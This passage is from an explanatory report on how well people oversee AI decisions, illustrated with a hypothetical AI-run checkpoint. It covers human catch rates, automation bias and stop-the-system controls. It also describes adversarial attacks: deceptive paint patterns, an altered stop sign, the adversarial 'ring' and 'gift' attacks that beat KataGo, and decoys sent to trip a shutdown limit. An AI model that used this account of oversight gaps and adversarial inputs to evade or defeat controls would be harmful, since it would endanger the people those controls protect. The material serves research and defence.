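If the guards' decisions always replaced the AI's, either group would triple the errors in an ordinary month. In the month with the shared fault, the AI gets 50,000 decisions wrong. If the guards' rates stayed the same, group A would cut that to about 6,500 and group B to about 46,000.

As the AI improves, overall accuracy becomes a less informative measure of how often people catch its errors. If the AI is right 99% of the time, guards who catch none of its errors could still be 99% accurate.

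### Where people were right and the models wrong

Shi and colleagues, whose error correlations were used in the checkpoint calculations, measured both rates on tasks related to AI safety. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 paid online raters on 3,957 items. Raters decided, for example, whether an AI assistant's message was deceptive, or whether a household robot should refuse a task. The most common answer among three raters counted as the human answer. The models were Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, which newer models have since surpassed.

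Without help, the human committees were right on 62.5% of items and Sonnet on 65.3%. The committees were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of all items, and the reverse happened on 15.5%. Sonnet was wrong on 34.7% of items, so the committees' catch rate was about 37%. Their false-correction rate was about 24%.

The researchers deliberately chose hard material, keeping only datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%. These figures are therefore useful for studying how errors overlap, but not for estimating how often models err in ordinary use.

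The kind of error people caught varied greatly between tasks. In one set of robot tasks, people correctly refused 48 unsafe ones that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only 2 that people accepted. This is good evidence that people can catch dangerous errors. With messages about insider trading, people mostly removed false alarms. They cleared 31 honest messages that Sonnet had wrongly flagged, but they missed 4 deceptive messages that Sonnet found and found none that Sonnet missed.

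### When people see the machine's answer

Shi and colleagues also tested two kinds of AI assistance. In one, raters saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short rationale. In the other, Gemini split the task into smaller questions and filled in its high-confidence answers, which raters could edit.

| | Human accuracy | Catch rate | False-correction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
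| No help, compared with Sonnet | 62.5% | 36.7% | 24% |
| Sonnet's possible answers | 61.7% | 20.6% | 16% |
| No help, compared with Gemini | 62.5% | 36.2% | 22% |
| Gemini's smaller questions | 64.5% | 21.8% | 11% |

Overall accuracy barely changed with either kind of help, but raters caught a much smaller share of the model's errors. Raters with help agreed with the model more often, whether it was right or wrong, so they also overturned fewer of its right answers. On detailed plans for unsafe robot tasks, human accuracy was 89.7% without help and 81.2% or 84.9% with it, depending on the kind.

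The comparison does not prove that the help caused the fall. The researchers collected the data for each condition in a separate study and had no record of assigning raters at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

One item shows how the help could have had this effect. Raters chose between two replies to a question about music and hormones. One reply ended by asking about a film the user had watched. All three unassisted raters picked that reply, as the original user had. The AI help described the film question as out of place or invented, and all six assisted raters picked the other reply. Nobody in the study could see the earlier conversation, where the film may have come up.

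Other experiments directly recorded how often people followed advice. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, participants saw a model's two leading answers to questions on which it had low confidence. They adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, participants followed an automated aid's advice to steer left or right on 75% of trials when it was correct and 57% when it was wrong. Making the aid more transparent did not significantly change how often they followed its wrong advice. People in both experiments could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but they still followed most of the bad advice.

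At the checkpoint, requiring a guard to agree with the AI limited wrongful shootings to 2,970 in the month with the fault, but this assumes the guard judged without seeing the AI's answer. If guards saw the answer and followed 57% to 61% of its wrong labels, there would be 28,000 to 30,000 wrongful shootings.

An army could instead collect both judgements separately and let software choose between them. Shi and colleagues tried this with 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and judges. Even when they chose the best-performing rule for each combination after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points below that of the better judge alone.

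The rules did worst where human corrections seemed most valuable. Across three datasets on safety and deception, three of the methods missed the same 59% or so of the available human corrections, compared with 3% or 4% across the other five datasets. On unsafe robot tasks, Sonnet sometimes gave the same wrong answer five times out of five, and the rule treated that consistency as confidence and so missed 39 human corrections. Sending a person only the cases the machine is unsure about would fail in the same way.

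### Nurses with good and misleading predictions

A study in *npj Digital Medicine* separated good advice from bad more deliberately. Mike Rayo, Dane Morey and their co-authors recruited more than 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses, according to Ohio State's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025). Each participant reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated their concern for each patient from 1 to 10. They worked without AI, with a predicted risk of an emergency, with AI notes on the patient's vital signs, or with both.

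The researchers measured how well participants distinguished emergencies from other cases. In their own account, AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), they report these results:

- When the predictions were most accurate, participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI.
- When the predictions were most misleading, they did 96% to 120% worse.

A fall of 100% on this scale means that participants no longer distinguished emergencies from other patients. A larger fall means that they were more worried about the patients who were not in danger than about the emergencies.

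The AI did badly on some cases that participants handled easily alone, but its misleading predictions cancelled out the apparent advantage of having the two check each other. Adding the notes to the predictions made no significant difference, which is evidence against the idea that an explanation will help people spot a bad recommendation.

An average could easily hide this result. If predictions are always either very good or very misleading, and the effect of each is in the middle of its range, the AI would improve average performance as long as it misled nurses in fewer than about 36% of cases. If it misled them in 10% of cases, average performance would be about 43% better than without AI, but the nurses would still be worse than useless at spotting emergencies in those cases.

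The study is a limited guide to hospitals because nearly all the participants were students, and ten selected cases can't show how often a real system misleads people. Still, it measured what people do when the machine is badly wrong, which is the right thing to measure.

### Are people better on rare cases?

One argument for keeping people involved is that they can learn from a few examples, while a machine needs many. If so, radiologists should do better than AI on rare diseases. *Comparative Advantage of Humans versus AI in the Long Tail* (Agarwal, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 227 radiologists, who read chest X-rays for signs of 79 conditions without AI help. The X-rays came from a set of 324 patients.

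The study measured concordance, which is how often a radiologist or AI ranked two patients in the same order as a panel of specialists did, by how likely each patient was to have a condition. Guessing scores 0.5. Radiologists averaged 0.58, and CheXzero, an AI system that learned from X-rays and their written reports, averaged 0.67. On the 12 conditions that an older system, CheXpert, could also assess, CheXzero beat the radiologists whether the condition was rare, fairly common or common.

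Agarwal and colleagues found no human advantage on rare diseases. CheXpert was a partial exception to the machines' success. It did well on the 12 conditions it covered, but these accounted for less than 60% of the positive findings, and it produced no predictions for the rest.

Deciding whom to treat is harder than ranking patients because it requires a threshold, which is hard to set for a rare condition. For 45 of the 79 conditions, the specialists didn't think any patient was more likely than not to have the condition. The study also didn't measure how often radiologists were right when CheXzero was wrong, and a less accurate reader could still have a useful catch rate. But an army shouldn't assume that its guards will judge a vehicle better than the AI does just because the vehicle is unusual.

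### The prevalence effect

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe measured this effect in a working breast-screening service in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013). Over nine months, they slipped 50 X-rays with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists. This raised the share of patients with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half showed cancer.

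The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, all six laboratory readers found the same seven, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. False alarms rose from 20% in the clinic to 27% in the laboratory, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Signal detection theory separates two possible causes. Let H be the share of targets a person finds and F the share of harmless cases the person flags, and let z convert each share to its position on a bell curve. Then

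d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Sensitivity, d′, measures how well a person tells targets from harmless cases. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence they need before reporting a target. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, attribute most of the effect to a stricter criterion. People may also stop searching sooner.

In the breast-screening figures, c rises from about −0.28 in the laboratory to 0.16 in the clinic, as the theory predicts, but d′ also falls from about 1.8 to 1.4. With only 50 cancers, chance could explain some of that fall, as could other differences between a clinic and a laboratory, which Evans and colleagues acknowledge.

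People tend to miss rare kinds of target even when these are mixed with more common ones. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

Adding more people may not help, because they share the bias. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which 10% of cases were targets and combining more judgements raised the miss rate. Voting had the same problem with the disguised vehicle, which most judges got wrong.

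Researchers disagree about how easy the effect is to reduce. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found misses easy to reduce in their laboratory task. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) describes the effect as stubborn and lists evidence of it among radiologists, airport screeners and drivers. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, blame wandering attention, which suggests rest or variety might help.

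Feedback may also matter. Caruso and colleagues cite experiments on road hazards and blood cells in which the effect appeared only when people were told after each case whether they had been right. A guard who is told "correct" each time he lets through a harmless vehicle learns, after hundreds of them, that attackers are rare.

### As the machine's errors become rarer

A person checking an AI is looking for its errors, which become rarer as the AI improves. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, participants looked for target letters in images on which a mock AI had drawn boxes. As the AI became more accurate, participants did better overall but more often accepted a box around the wrong letter. Those who noticed that a poor version was unreliable searched more thoroughly and found more of the target letters it had missed.

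Patterson and Kunar (*The message matters*, 2024) report that computer aids for breast screening help when they are right, but that misses and false alarms both increase when they fail.

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon also argue, according to a summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, that paying people to stay vigilant costs more as AI errors become rarer. In a simple version, a checker receives a bonus only for catching an error. If checking one decision takes effort worth $1 and the AI errs once in 100 decisions, the bonus has to be at least $100 to make checking worthwhile. If the AI errs once in 10,000 decisions, the bonus has to be at least $10,000. An employer might reasonably decide not to pay that much, but then it can't rely on people to check.

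During the month of the checkpoint fault, half the AI's decisions are wrong, so errors are no longer rare, and guards who had been approving everything might soon become suspicious. The prevalence effect is a bigger threat when a single severe error comes after months of good decisions, or in the first hours of a fault.

Having people make their own judgement before they see the machine's could also help. In Kunar (2022), *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, participants who searched each breast X-ray before seeing the computer's marks missed fewer cancers than those who saw the marks from the start, with no increase in false alarms. Guards could also record their own judgement first, although they may not have time.

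### The catch rate on severe errors

An army needs to know how often guards catch severe errors before it credits them with reducing tail risk. The catch rate for all errors could mislead it badly. In the harm table, the AI's 1,000 errors were 900 needless delays, each with a severity of 1, and 100 grave errors, each with a severity of 100. If guards caught 95% of the delays and 30% of the grave errors, they would catch 88.5% of all errors but prevent only about 35% of the harm.

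The army could measure how often guards catch the AI's errors by planting some, as Evans and colleagues planted cancers. It could occasionally show guards a recorded vehicle with a wrong AI label and see whether they object. The planted errors would have to be grave and rare, and guards would have to see the AI's answer exactly as they do in normal work. The test should also count how often guards reject correct labels, because guards who objected to everything would catch every error.

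*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. They noticed omissions about as often as other errors, whereas AI judges in a different test were much worse at noticing omissions. Most of the severe errors in NOHARM were omissions, so a physician might still catch some that a second AI would miss.

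A catch rate is much quicker to measure than the chance of a shared fault. Ruling out a shared fault in more than one month in a hundred would take almost 25 years. If the army planted one error per 1,000 decisions, it would get 100 results a month from its 1,000 checkpoints, though each checkpoint would see a planted error only about every ten months. If guards caught 70 of the 100, the true rate would probably be between 60% and 78%. If they caught all of just 29 planted errors, that would show with 95% confidence that the rate was at least 90%, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%.

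These calculations assume that guards miss errors independently, but a new kind of camouflage could fool all of them at once. The army can also plant only the kinds of errors it has already thought of, and a guard watching recorded vehicles on a quiet day is under less pressure than a Patriot crew in war. A high catch rate would therefore justify confidence in the guards only for errors and conditions like those in the test.

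## Choosing between review of each decision and the power to stop the system

A catch rate applies when people check decisions one at a time. An army could instead leave individual decisions to the AI and give people the power to stop the whole system. Both arrangements involve humans who are less accurate than the AI, and the number of extra ordinary errors they cause depends heavily on when they step in.

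### What one fault can do before someone corrects it

Scharre gives no formula for damage potential, the harm a failing system could do before a person corrects it, but a rough one for identical weapons would be

D = N × s × min(rT, M)

where N is the number of weapons, s is the harm done by one wrong strike, r is the number of wrong strikes each weapon makes per hour, T is the number of hours before someone intervenes, and M is the number of missiles each weapon carries. Suppose each of the 500 faulty drones in the earlier example, with six missiles apiece, hits two wrong targets an hour. Stopping them after an hour limits the total to 1,000. After three hours they have no missiles left, so stopping them achieves nothing.

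The type of control largely determines T. A semi-autonomous weapon waits for a person's approval before each engagement, while a supervised one carries on unless a person intervenes. Nobody can intervene while a fully autonomous weapon performs its task. In practice, supervision can do very little good. Scharre compares such supervision to offering an inattentive driver the steering wheel at highway speed in dense traffic.

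He illustrates the differences with four weapons that attack enemy radars. The HARM missile and the Harpy, which circles over an area until it finds a radar, are real. The other two are hypothetical drones. All four could use the same seeker, the part that recognises a target. Suppose that seeker starts mistaking friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars.

| Weapon | Who chooses the target | Time in the air | Wrong targets one weapon could hit before a person can step in |
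|---|---|---|---|
| HARM missile | A person, before launch | About 4.5 minutes | One |
| Harpy | The weapon | More than 2.5 hours | One |
| Drone that asks for approval | A person, for each strike | Long patrol | One |
| Fully autonomous drone | The weapon | Perhaps 8 to 24 hours | As many as it has missiles for |

A test of the seeker alone would give all four the same average accuracy. The HARM is the least dangerous because its flight is short, and it could hit a wrong target only if one were near the intended target during that time. A Harpy has hours to find a wrong target over a wide area. A crew firing HARMs one at a time could stop after the first bad hit, but it may be unable to recall 20 Harpies already in the air, which could hit 20 wrong targets. A crew that fired 20 HARMs at once would lose much of the advantage of being able to stop.

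The person approving the drone's strikes doesn't have to be especially good at spotting wrong targets, because someone who wrongly approves the first strike can refuse the rest once its result is known. Similarly, an operator confirms each target before the American C-RAM system fires at rockets and mortar rounds aimed at bases. The system's software tracks the incoming rounds and blocks fire near friendly aircraft.

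### Two ways to use people at the checkpoints

Suppose reviewers look at every decision the checkpoint AI makes. They catch 60% of its errors but overturn 2% of its correct decisions. In an ordinary month, that leaves

0.4 × 1,000 + 0.02 × 99,000 = 400 + 1,980 = 2,380 errors

and in the month with the shared fault,

0.4 × 50,000 + 0.02 × 50,000 = 20,000 + 1,000 = 21,000 errors.

The long-run average is 0.99 × 2,380 + 0.01 × 21,000, or about 2,566.

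Suppose a team watches for signs of a fault but never changes individual decisions. It recognises the fault after three days, shuts the AI down and returns all decisions to the guards for the other 27 days of the month. The AI makes 5,000 errors in those three days and the guards make 2,700 afterwards, for a total of 7,700. The average is 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 7,700, or 1,067.

Such a team will sometimes stop a healthy system. If it does so in 10% of ordinary months, and the guards then do the whole month's work, the average becomes

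0.99 × (0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 3,000) + 0.01 × 7,700 = 1,265 errors.

| | Average errors per month | Errors in the month with the fault |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 1,490 | 50,000 |
| People review every decision | 2,566 | 21,000 |
| People stop the AI after three days | 1,067 | 7,700 |
| The same, with false alarms in 10% of ordinary months | 1,265 | 7,700 |

Reviewing each decision cuts errors in the worst month by more than half but raises average errors by 72%. Giving a team the power to stop the system reduces both, even with false alarms. Reviewers add most of their errors in ordinary months, when the 2% of correct AI decisions they wrongly overturn is almost twice the number of errors the AI makes. The stopping team adds errors only while an AI that is working properly is switched off.

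Better reviewers could improve both figures too. They would lower the average if they overturned fewer than about 0.9% of correct decisions, though Shi and colleagues measured rates of 11% to 24% on deliberately hard questions. Stopping the system tolerates more frequent mistakes, keeping the average below that of the AI alone unless false alarms occur in more than about 21% of ordinary months. The worst month depends more on how quickly the team stops the system, since each day of delay adds nearly 1,600 errors. If the team took twelve days to recognise the fault, its worst month would be slightly worse than the reviewers'.

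### Noticing the fault in time

The three-day figure depends on the results of wrong decisions becoming visible. Complaints about needless delays might reach the team within hours, but if the fault made the AI let attackers through, the team might not find out until a bomb went off.

People can be slow to understand a failing system even when they know something is wrong. Scharre recounts that in the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators took eight minutes to find a closed cooling valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find another that had stuck open. A team that only has to stop a system can act before it knows the cause. But stopping the system may not end the danger. At Three Mile Island, an automatic safety device had already halted the nuclear reaction, but the core still needed cooling.

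Harm also has to build up slowly enough for a stop to prevent most of it. If the checkpoint fault made the AI shoot at half the harmless vehicles, there would be 4,950 wrongful shootings in the first three days, and the guards' mistakes after the stop would bring the month's total to about 7,600. If the AI and a guard had to agree before anyone shot, the total would be at most 2,970, provided the guards judged without seeing the AI's answer. Requiring agreement beforehand seems the better protection against acts that nobody can undo, even though it lets more attackers through. An army could require agreement for shootings and rely on the power to stop the system where the only harm is a delay.

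The order to stop must also work. Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* notes that a software "kill switch" is useful only if the communications link holds and the weapon still responds to commands. Crews of today's supervised weapons are usually on the same ship or base as the weapon and can disable it by hand. Remote operators can use only the software switch, and a hacker who made the weapon misfire might also have blocked their commands.

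Designers must also decide what a weapon does if it loses contact with its operators. Under a "fail-safe" rule, it attacks only targets that people have already approved, while under a "fail-deadly" rule, it keeps choosing its own targets. Scharre describes an intermediate option in which the weapon may fire on new targets only to defend itself. He accepts that fail-deadly could sometimes be less risky for friendly forces, since a weapon that stops firing may leave them exposed.

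### Whether people can still do the work

The calculation assumes that the guards get 3% of decisions wrong when they take over. If they were out of practice and got 10% wrong, the month with the fault would have 14,000 errors. With false alarms in 10% of ordinary months, the average would rise to about 2,020, which is higher than if the AI were never stopped. At that rate of false alarms, stopping the AI lowers the average only if the guards' error rate is below about 5%.

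The loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 shows how badly a handover can go. The airspeed indicators froze, and the autopilot disengaged. According to Scharre, the pilots recognised within eleven seconds that they had lost their airspeed readings, while the aircraft was still flying normally. They then made a series of errors that stalled it, and all 228 people on board died. Scharre attributes their confusion partly to poor displays and automation that was hard to understand.

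An army could keep its guards in practice by giving them a tenth of the ordinary work. This would add about 200 errors in an ordinary month, so keeping the power to stop the system reduces accuracy even if the army never uses it. The army would also have to keep paying enough guards to run 1,000 checkpoints at short notice, which removes much of the financial reason for using the AI.

### Checking a random sample

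People can look for a fault without reviewing every decision. Suppose guards judge recordings of 100 randomly chosen vehicles a day, about 3% of the total, without seeing the AI's answers. Their answers don't change what happens at the checkpoints, so they add no errors there. If the guards wrongly judge 3% of vehicles, independently of the AI's errors, they will disagree with the AI about four times a day in an ordinary month and about 50 times a day during the fault.

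An alarm set at 15 disagreements would almost certainly go off on the first day of the fault, and it would give a false alarm in fewer than one in a thousand ordinary months. Stopping the AI after one day instead of three would cut the worst month from 7,700 errors to about 4,600. The sample also gives a warning before anyone knows the outcomes of the AI's decisions.

But the alarm works only if the guards can recognize the AI's errors. If they caught just 10% of its errors and rejected 2.1% of its correct decisions, as one group of guards did in the earlier example, disagreements would rise only from about two a day to six. The alarm would then have less than a 5% chance of going off during the whole month. A random sample is also a poor way to find a single disaster, because if the AI made one fatal mistake in a month, the sample would have only about a 3% chance of including it.

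### Limits that work before anyone notices

An automatic limit can halt a system without waiting for a person to recognise the fault. Stock markets use such limits. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones share index fell by nearly 10% within minutes, and automated trading at least made the fall worse. Regulators responded with circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices fall too fast. On one day in August 2015, more than 1,000 of them tripped.

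A market halt applies to everyone trading there, but Scharre notes that war has no arbiter who can call a "time out". An army that halts its own weapons can't count on the enemy to do the same.

Limits on number, area and time would have very different effects at the checkpoints:

- **Number.** With the detection rates used earlier, the AI shoots at about 65 vehicles a day, roughly half of them attackers. During a fault that made it shoot at half the harmless vehicles, that would rise to about 1,680. If the system shut down after 130 shootings in a day, it would stop within about two hours in steady traffic. Even after adding the guards' mistakes for the rest of the month, there would be about 3,100 wrongful shootings, compared with 7,600 when people took three days to react.
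- **Area.** If the army used the AI at only 100 of the 1,000 checkpoints, the month with the fault would have 7,700 errors of all kinds, the same as stopping after three days. But the guards would be making the other 90% of decisions all the time, so the average would be about 2,850 errors instead of 1,067.
- **Time.** The AI's authority could expire every three days unless a commander renewed it. This would limit the fault to three days only if the commander checked for it before renewing.

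Government experts have discussed such limits for autonomous weapons under a UN treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Their 2023 report called for limits on the types of target and on the duration and scope of operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. A later draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), adds a limit on the number of engagements a weapon may carry out by itself. Under the draft, states should also ensure that people can deactivate a weapon in time, that the weapon can deactivate or destroy itself, or both.

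These limits still allow a weapon to choose its own targets for a while. In an automatic United Nations transcript from 4 September 2026, Turkey's delegate says the text's references to control should not be read as requiring constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. Human Rights Watch had urged states, in *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), to keep both the operational limits and the ability to deactivate a weapon.

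The experts adopted a final report that September, but Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes it as significantly watered down, partly because it no longer mentions predictability or reliability. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that in November the treaty's members agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The talks have therefore not produced binding limits, though an army could adopt its own.

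The army would have to set such limits carefully. The checkpoint limit of 130 shootings would not catch a fault that lets attackers through, and a real mass attack could reach the limit and shut down the AI when the army most needed it. An enemy who learned the number could also send 130 decoys to trigger the shutdown before attacking.

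## How an opponent exploits errors in machine perception

Most of the checkpoint calculations so far assume that vehicles arrive by chance. An attacker will choose the vehicle, its paint and the time of day to make the AI as likely as possible to err.

### Average-case and worst-case error

Average-case error weights each possible input by how often it turns up in ordinary use:

average-case error = Σ P(x)e(x)

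where P(x) is the probability of meeting input x, and e(x) is the probability that the system gets it wrong. A test on ordinary cases estimates this figure. Against an opponent, the relevant figure is

worst-case error = the largest e(x) for any x in A

where A is the set of inputs the opponent can produce. P(x) does not appear in the second formula, so the rarity of an error gives no protection.

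Suppose a certain paint pattern makes the checkpoint AI miss 90% of the attackers who use it. By chance, one attacker in a million would drive a vehicle with that pattern. With 1,000 attackers a month, this would happen about once every 83 years, so no feasible trial would reveal the problem. If the attackers discover the pattern and all use it, the AI lets through 900 of them a month instead of 50. Its average accuracy falls only from 99.0% to 98.1%, because it still classifies the 99,000 harmless vehicles as accurately as before.

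Worst-case error can be a poor measure for comparing systems. If a system always gives the same answer to the same input, a single mistake on any input the opponent can choose makes its worst-case error 100%. Researchers therefore often measure the share of ordinary cases a system gets wrong when an opponent can make a limited change to each one, such as a small alteration to each pixel. If a model is right on 95 images out of 100 and an opponent can flip 60 of those answers, its error rate under attack is 65%. That figure applies only to the kinds of change the researchers allowed.

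### How a small change can move the answer

An adversarial input is an object, image or action designed to make a decision-maker err. The simplest explanation of how one can work uses a classifier that multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

It answers "threat" if the score is above some threshold. If every pixel can change by at most ε, the largest possible change in the score is

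ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels, each with a weight of size 0.001, and each pixel changes by 1% of the brightness range. Random changes mostly cancel out and typically move the score by 0.001. If every change pushes the score in the same direction, it moves by 0.1, 100 times as far. A person might see no difference between the two altered images.

Real image models are far more complicated, but many of them respond to small changes roughly as this sum does. A model can therefore work well despite rain, dust and camera noise and still fail when an opponent chooses the change, so testing it in bad weather doesn't measure how well it resists deliberate attacks.

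An input made to fool one model often transfers, meaning that it also fools another. Models that learned similar tasks from similar images tend to rely on similar features, so a change to an image that moves one model's answer often moves the other's in the same direction. An opponent who can't get hold of an army's AI could develop these inputs on a public model instead.

Fooling a model is harder with a physical object than with a digital image. When a camera captures a pattern painted on a vehicle, distance blurs the pattern's fine detail, the viewing angle distorts its shape, and sun and shadow change its colours. The pattern has to fool the model in most of these conditions.

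Suppose the AI takes a majority vote over 20 video frames. If errors in different frames were independent, a pattern that fooled the AI in 30% of frames would fool the majority vote only about 2% of the time, while one that fooled it in 70% would do so about 95% of the time. Successive frames look alike, however, so the weaker pattern would probably succeed more often.

The usual example of a physical attack is a road sign. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA (2019), describes a visually altered stop sign that a machine-learning system read as a 45 mph speed limit, although a person would have recognized it easily.

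### A weak player that beats KataGo

The clearest evidence that a system can perform very well on average and still have an easily exploited flaw comes from Go, a board game in which players surround territory and capture groups of stones by enclosing them. The Go program KataGo is far stronger than any person under normal conditions. Its neural network processes the board much as an image model processes a picture, and the program then examines possible sequences of moves before choosing one.

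In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program to beat the Go program KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its internal parameters. The attacking program played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of each game, whereas KataGo had learned by playing against itself.

The first attack led a version of KataGo that did not look ahead to pass too early and lose under the scoring rules for computer play. A simple rule about when KataGo could pass stopped the attack, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against the repaired version.

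The researchers then trained a new attacker against the repaired version. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo when KataGo examined about 4,000 positions per move, enough to make it much stronger than the best human players. With ten million positions per move, which takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

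The attacker plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it. A ranking by average strength would put KataGo first, followed by professionals, amateurs and the attacker, and would wrongly predict that KataGo beats the attacker easily.

KataGo's win estimates also gave no useful warning. For most of a typical lost game, it estimated its chance of winning at more than 99%, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture. A safeguard that brought in a person whenever the program's confidence was low would have done so far too late.

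Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these flaws before. KataGo's long record came from games against opponents who tried to win by playing good Go.

### From one program to others

Without further training, the attacking program won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other strong Go programs. The attack transferred weakly, though even these win rates are remarkable for a program that loses to amateurs.

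People transferred the attack much better. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and learned to use the ring strategy without a computer. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving it nine handicap stones, enough for a human professional to beat practically anyone. He also beat Leela Zero, and other people have since used the strategy against ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt.

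The computer search found the flaw, and a person worked out the general idea and applied it elsewhere. An army should therefore be cautious about relying on a test in which an automated attack developed against another system fails against its own, because a person who understands the flaw may be able to adapt the attack.

A more recent match shows how unusual these wins were. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one. He had a two-stone handicap, worth a lead of about 17 points, according to Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). He had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. In the second game he won by simplifying the position early and protecting his lead.

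PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* presents Shin as the first human to defeat KataGo, but humans had already beaten it with the ring strategy. Shin, the best player in the world, needed a head start to win by playing well, while an expert who knew the flaw could give KataGo a far larger head start and still win. The two faced different versions of KataGo, so the comparison is only approximate.

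### Three attempts to repair the flaw

A beginner can learn to defend against the ring attack from a short explanation, so we might expect a program as strong as KataGo to learn it easily. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences and trained new attackers against each.

The first defence was to train KataGo on the known attack. From December 2022, its developer started a small share of the program's practice games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The original attacker then won none of 50 games against a May 2023 version of KataGo that examined 32 positions per move. But after further training, the attacker won 47% of games against that version, even when KataGo examined about 4,000 positions per move.

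For the second defence, the researchers ran nine rounds in which they trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. The third defence used a different type of neural network. KataGo's network is convolutional, so it builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, which might explain why it misjudges a large ring. The researchers trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

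| Defence | Positions examined per move | Games won by the new attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None (2022 version) | about 4,000 | 97% |
| None (2022 version) | 10 million | 72% |
| Training on known attacks (May 2024 version) | about 65,000 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | about 65,000 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | about 65,000 | 78% |

All three defended programs still lost to versions of the ring attack in which the attackers varied the size of the ring or the stones inside it. Tseng and colleagues say these differences are subtle to people and hardly affect how hard the attack is to stop, but the programs did not carry over what they had learned from one version to the next.

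More training on past attacks did not steadily reduce KataGo's losses. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research, reports that a new attacker won 27% of games against the December 2023 version when KataGo searched about 65,000 positions per move. The developer then added positions from that attack to KataGo's training, but the next attacker won 56% of games against the May 2024 version with the same amount of search. Some of that increase may be due to a better attacker.

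The researchers also found a different flaw, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and can't recapture because of a rule against repeating an earlier position. This "gift" attack won 91% of games when the December 2023 version examined 512 positions per move, though it did worse when KataGo looked further ahead. A commenter on *Beyond the Board* explains that the exact form of the repetition rule makes no difference in more than 99.9% of positions, and that the network seems not to take it into account. Ignoring the rule rarely matters in ordinary games, but the attacker steers the game into one of the rare positions where the rule decides the result.

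*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports a more encouraging result from a network that combines convolutional and transformer layers. In 720 games that began with a ring already on the board, the original attacker beat a purely convolutional network 70% of the time and the mixed network 24% of the time. But that attacker had not been retrained against the mixed network, and earlier work on KataGo showed that a network can do well against a fixed attacker and still lose to one that adapts.

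Volunteers have continued to train KataGo, and its training site lists stronger networks from March and April 2026. Tseng and colleagues tested no version later than May 2024, so their results don't show whether the newer networks still have the flaw.

### How far Go is a guide to weapons

Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Tseng and colleagues argue that Go should be one of the easier settings for building a robust system, because the opponent has a limited set of legal moves and the programs play so much better than people. An enemy outdoors can change the target, the background and the signals that reach the sensors, and can choose the weather in which it attacks.

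A Go attacker can practise over thousands of games against an exact copy of the target system, but an enemy at a checkpoint may not have one. The attacks on Go systems are still a strong reason not to infer robustness from average performance, but they don't show how likely an enemy is to fool a particular weapon.

Research on images has not settled whether vision transformers are more robust than convolutional networks. Tseng and colleagues cite studies that found transformers modestly more robust, others that dispute this, and one that found them more vulnerable to patches, which are visible patterns that cover part of an image. An opponent may have another way to attack vision-language models, which process images and text together, because they can also respond to words in the scene.

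### What military testing has established

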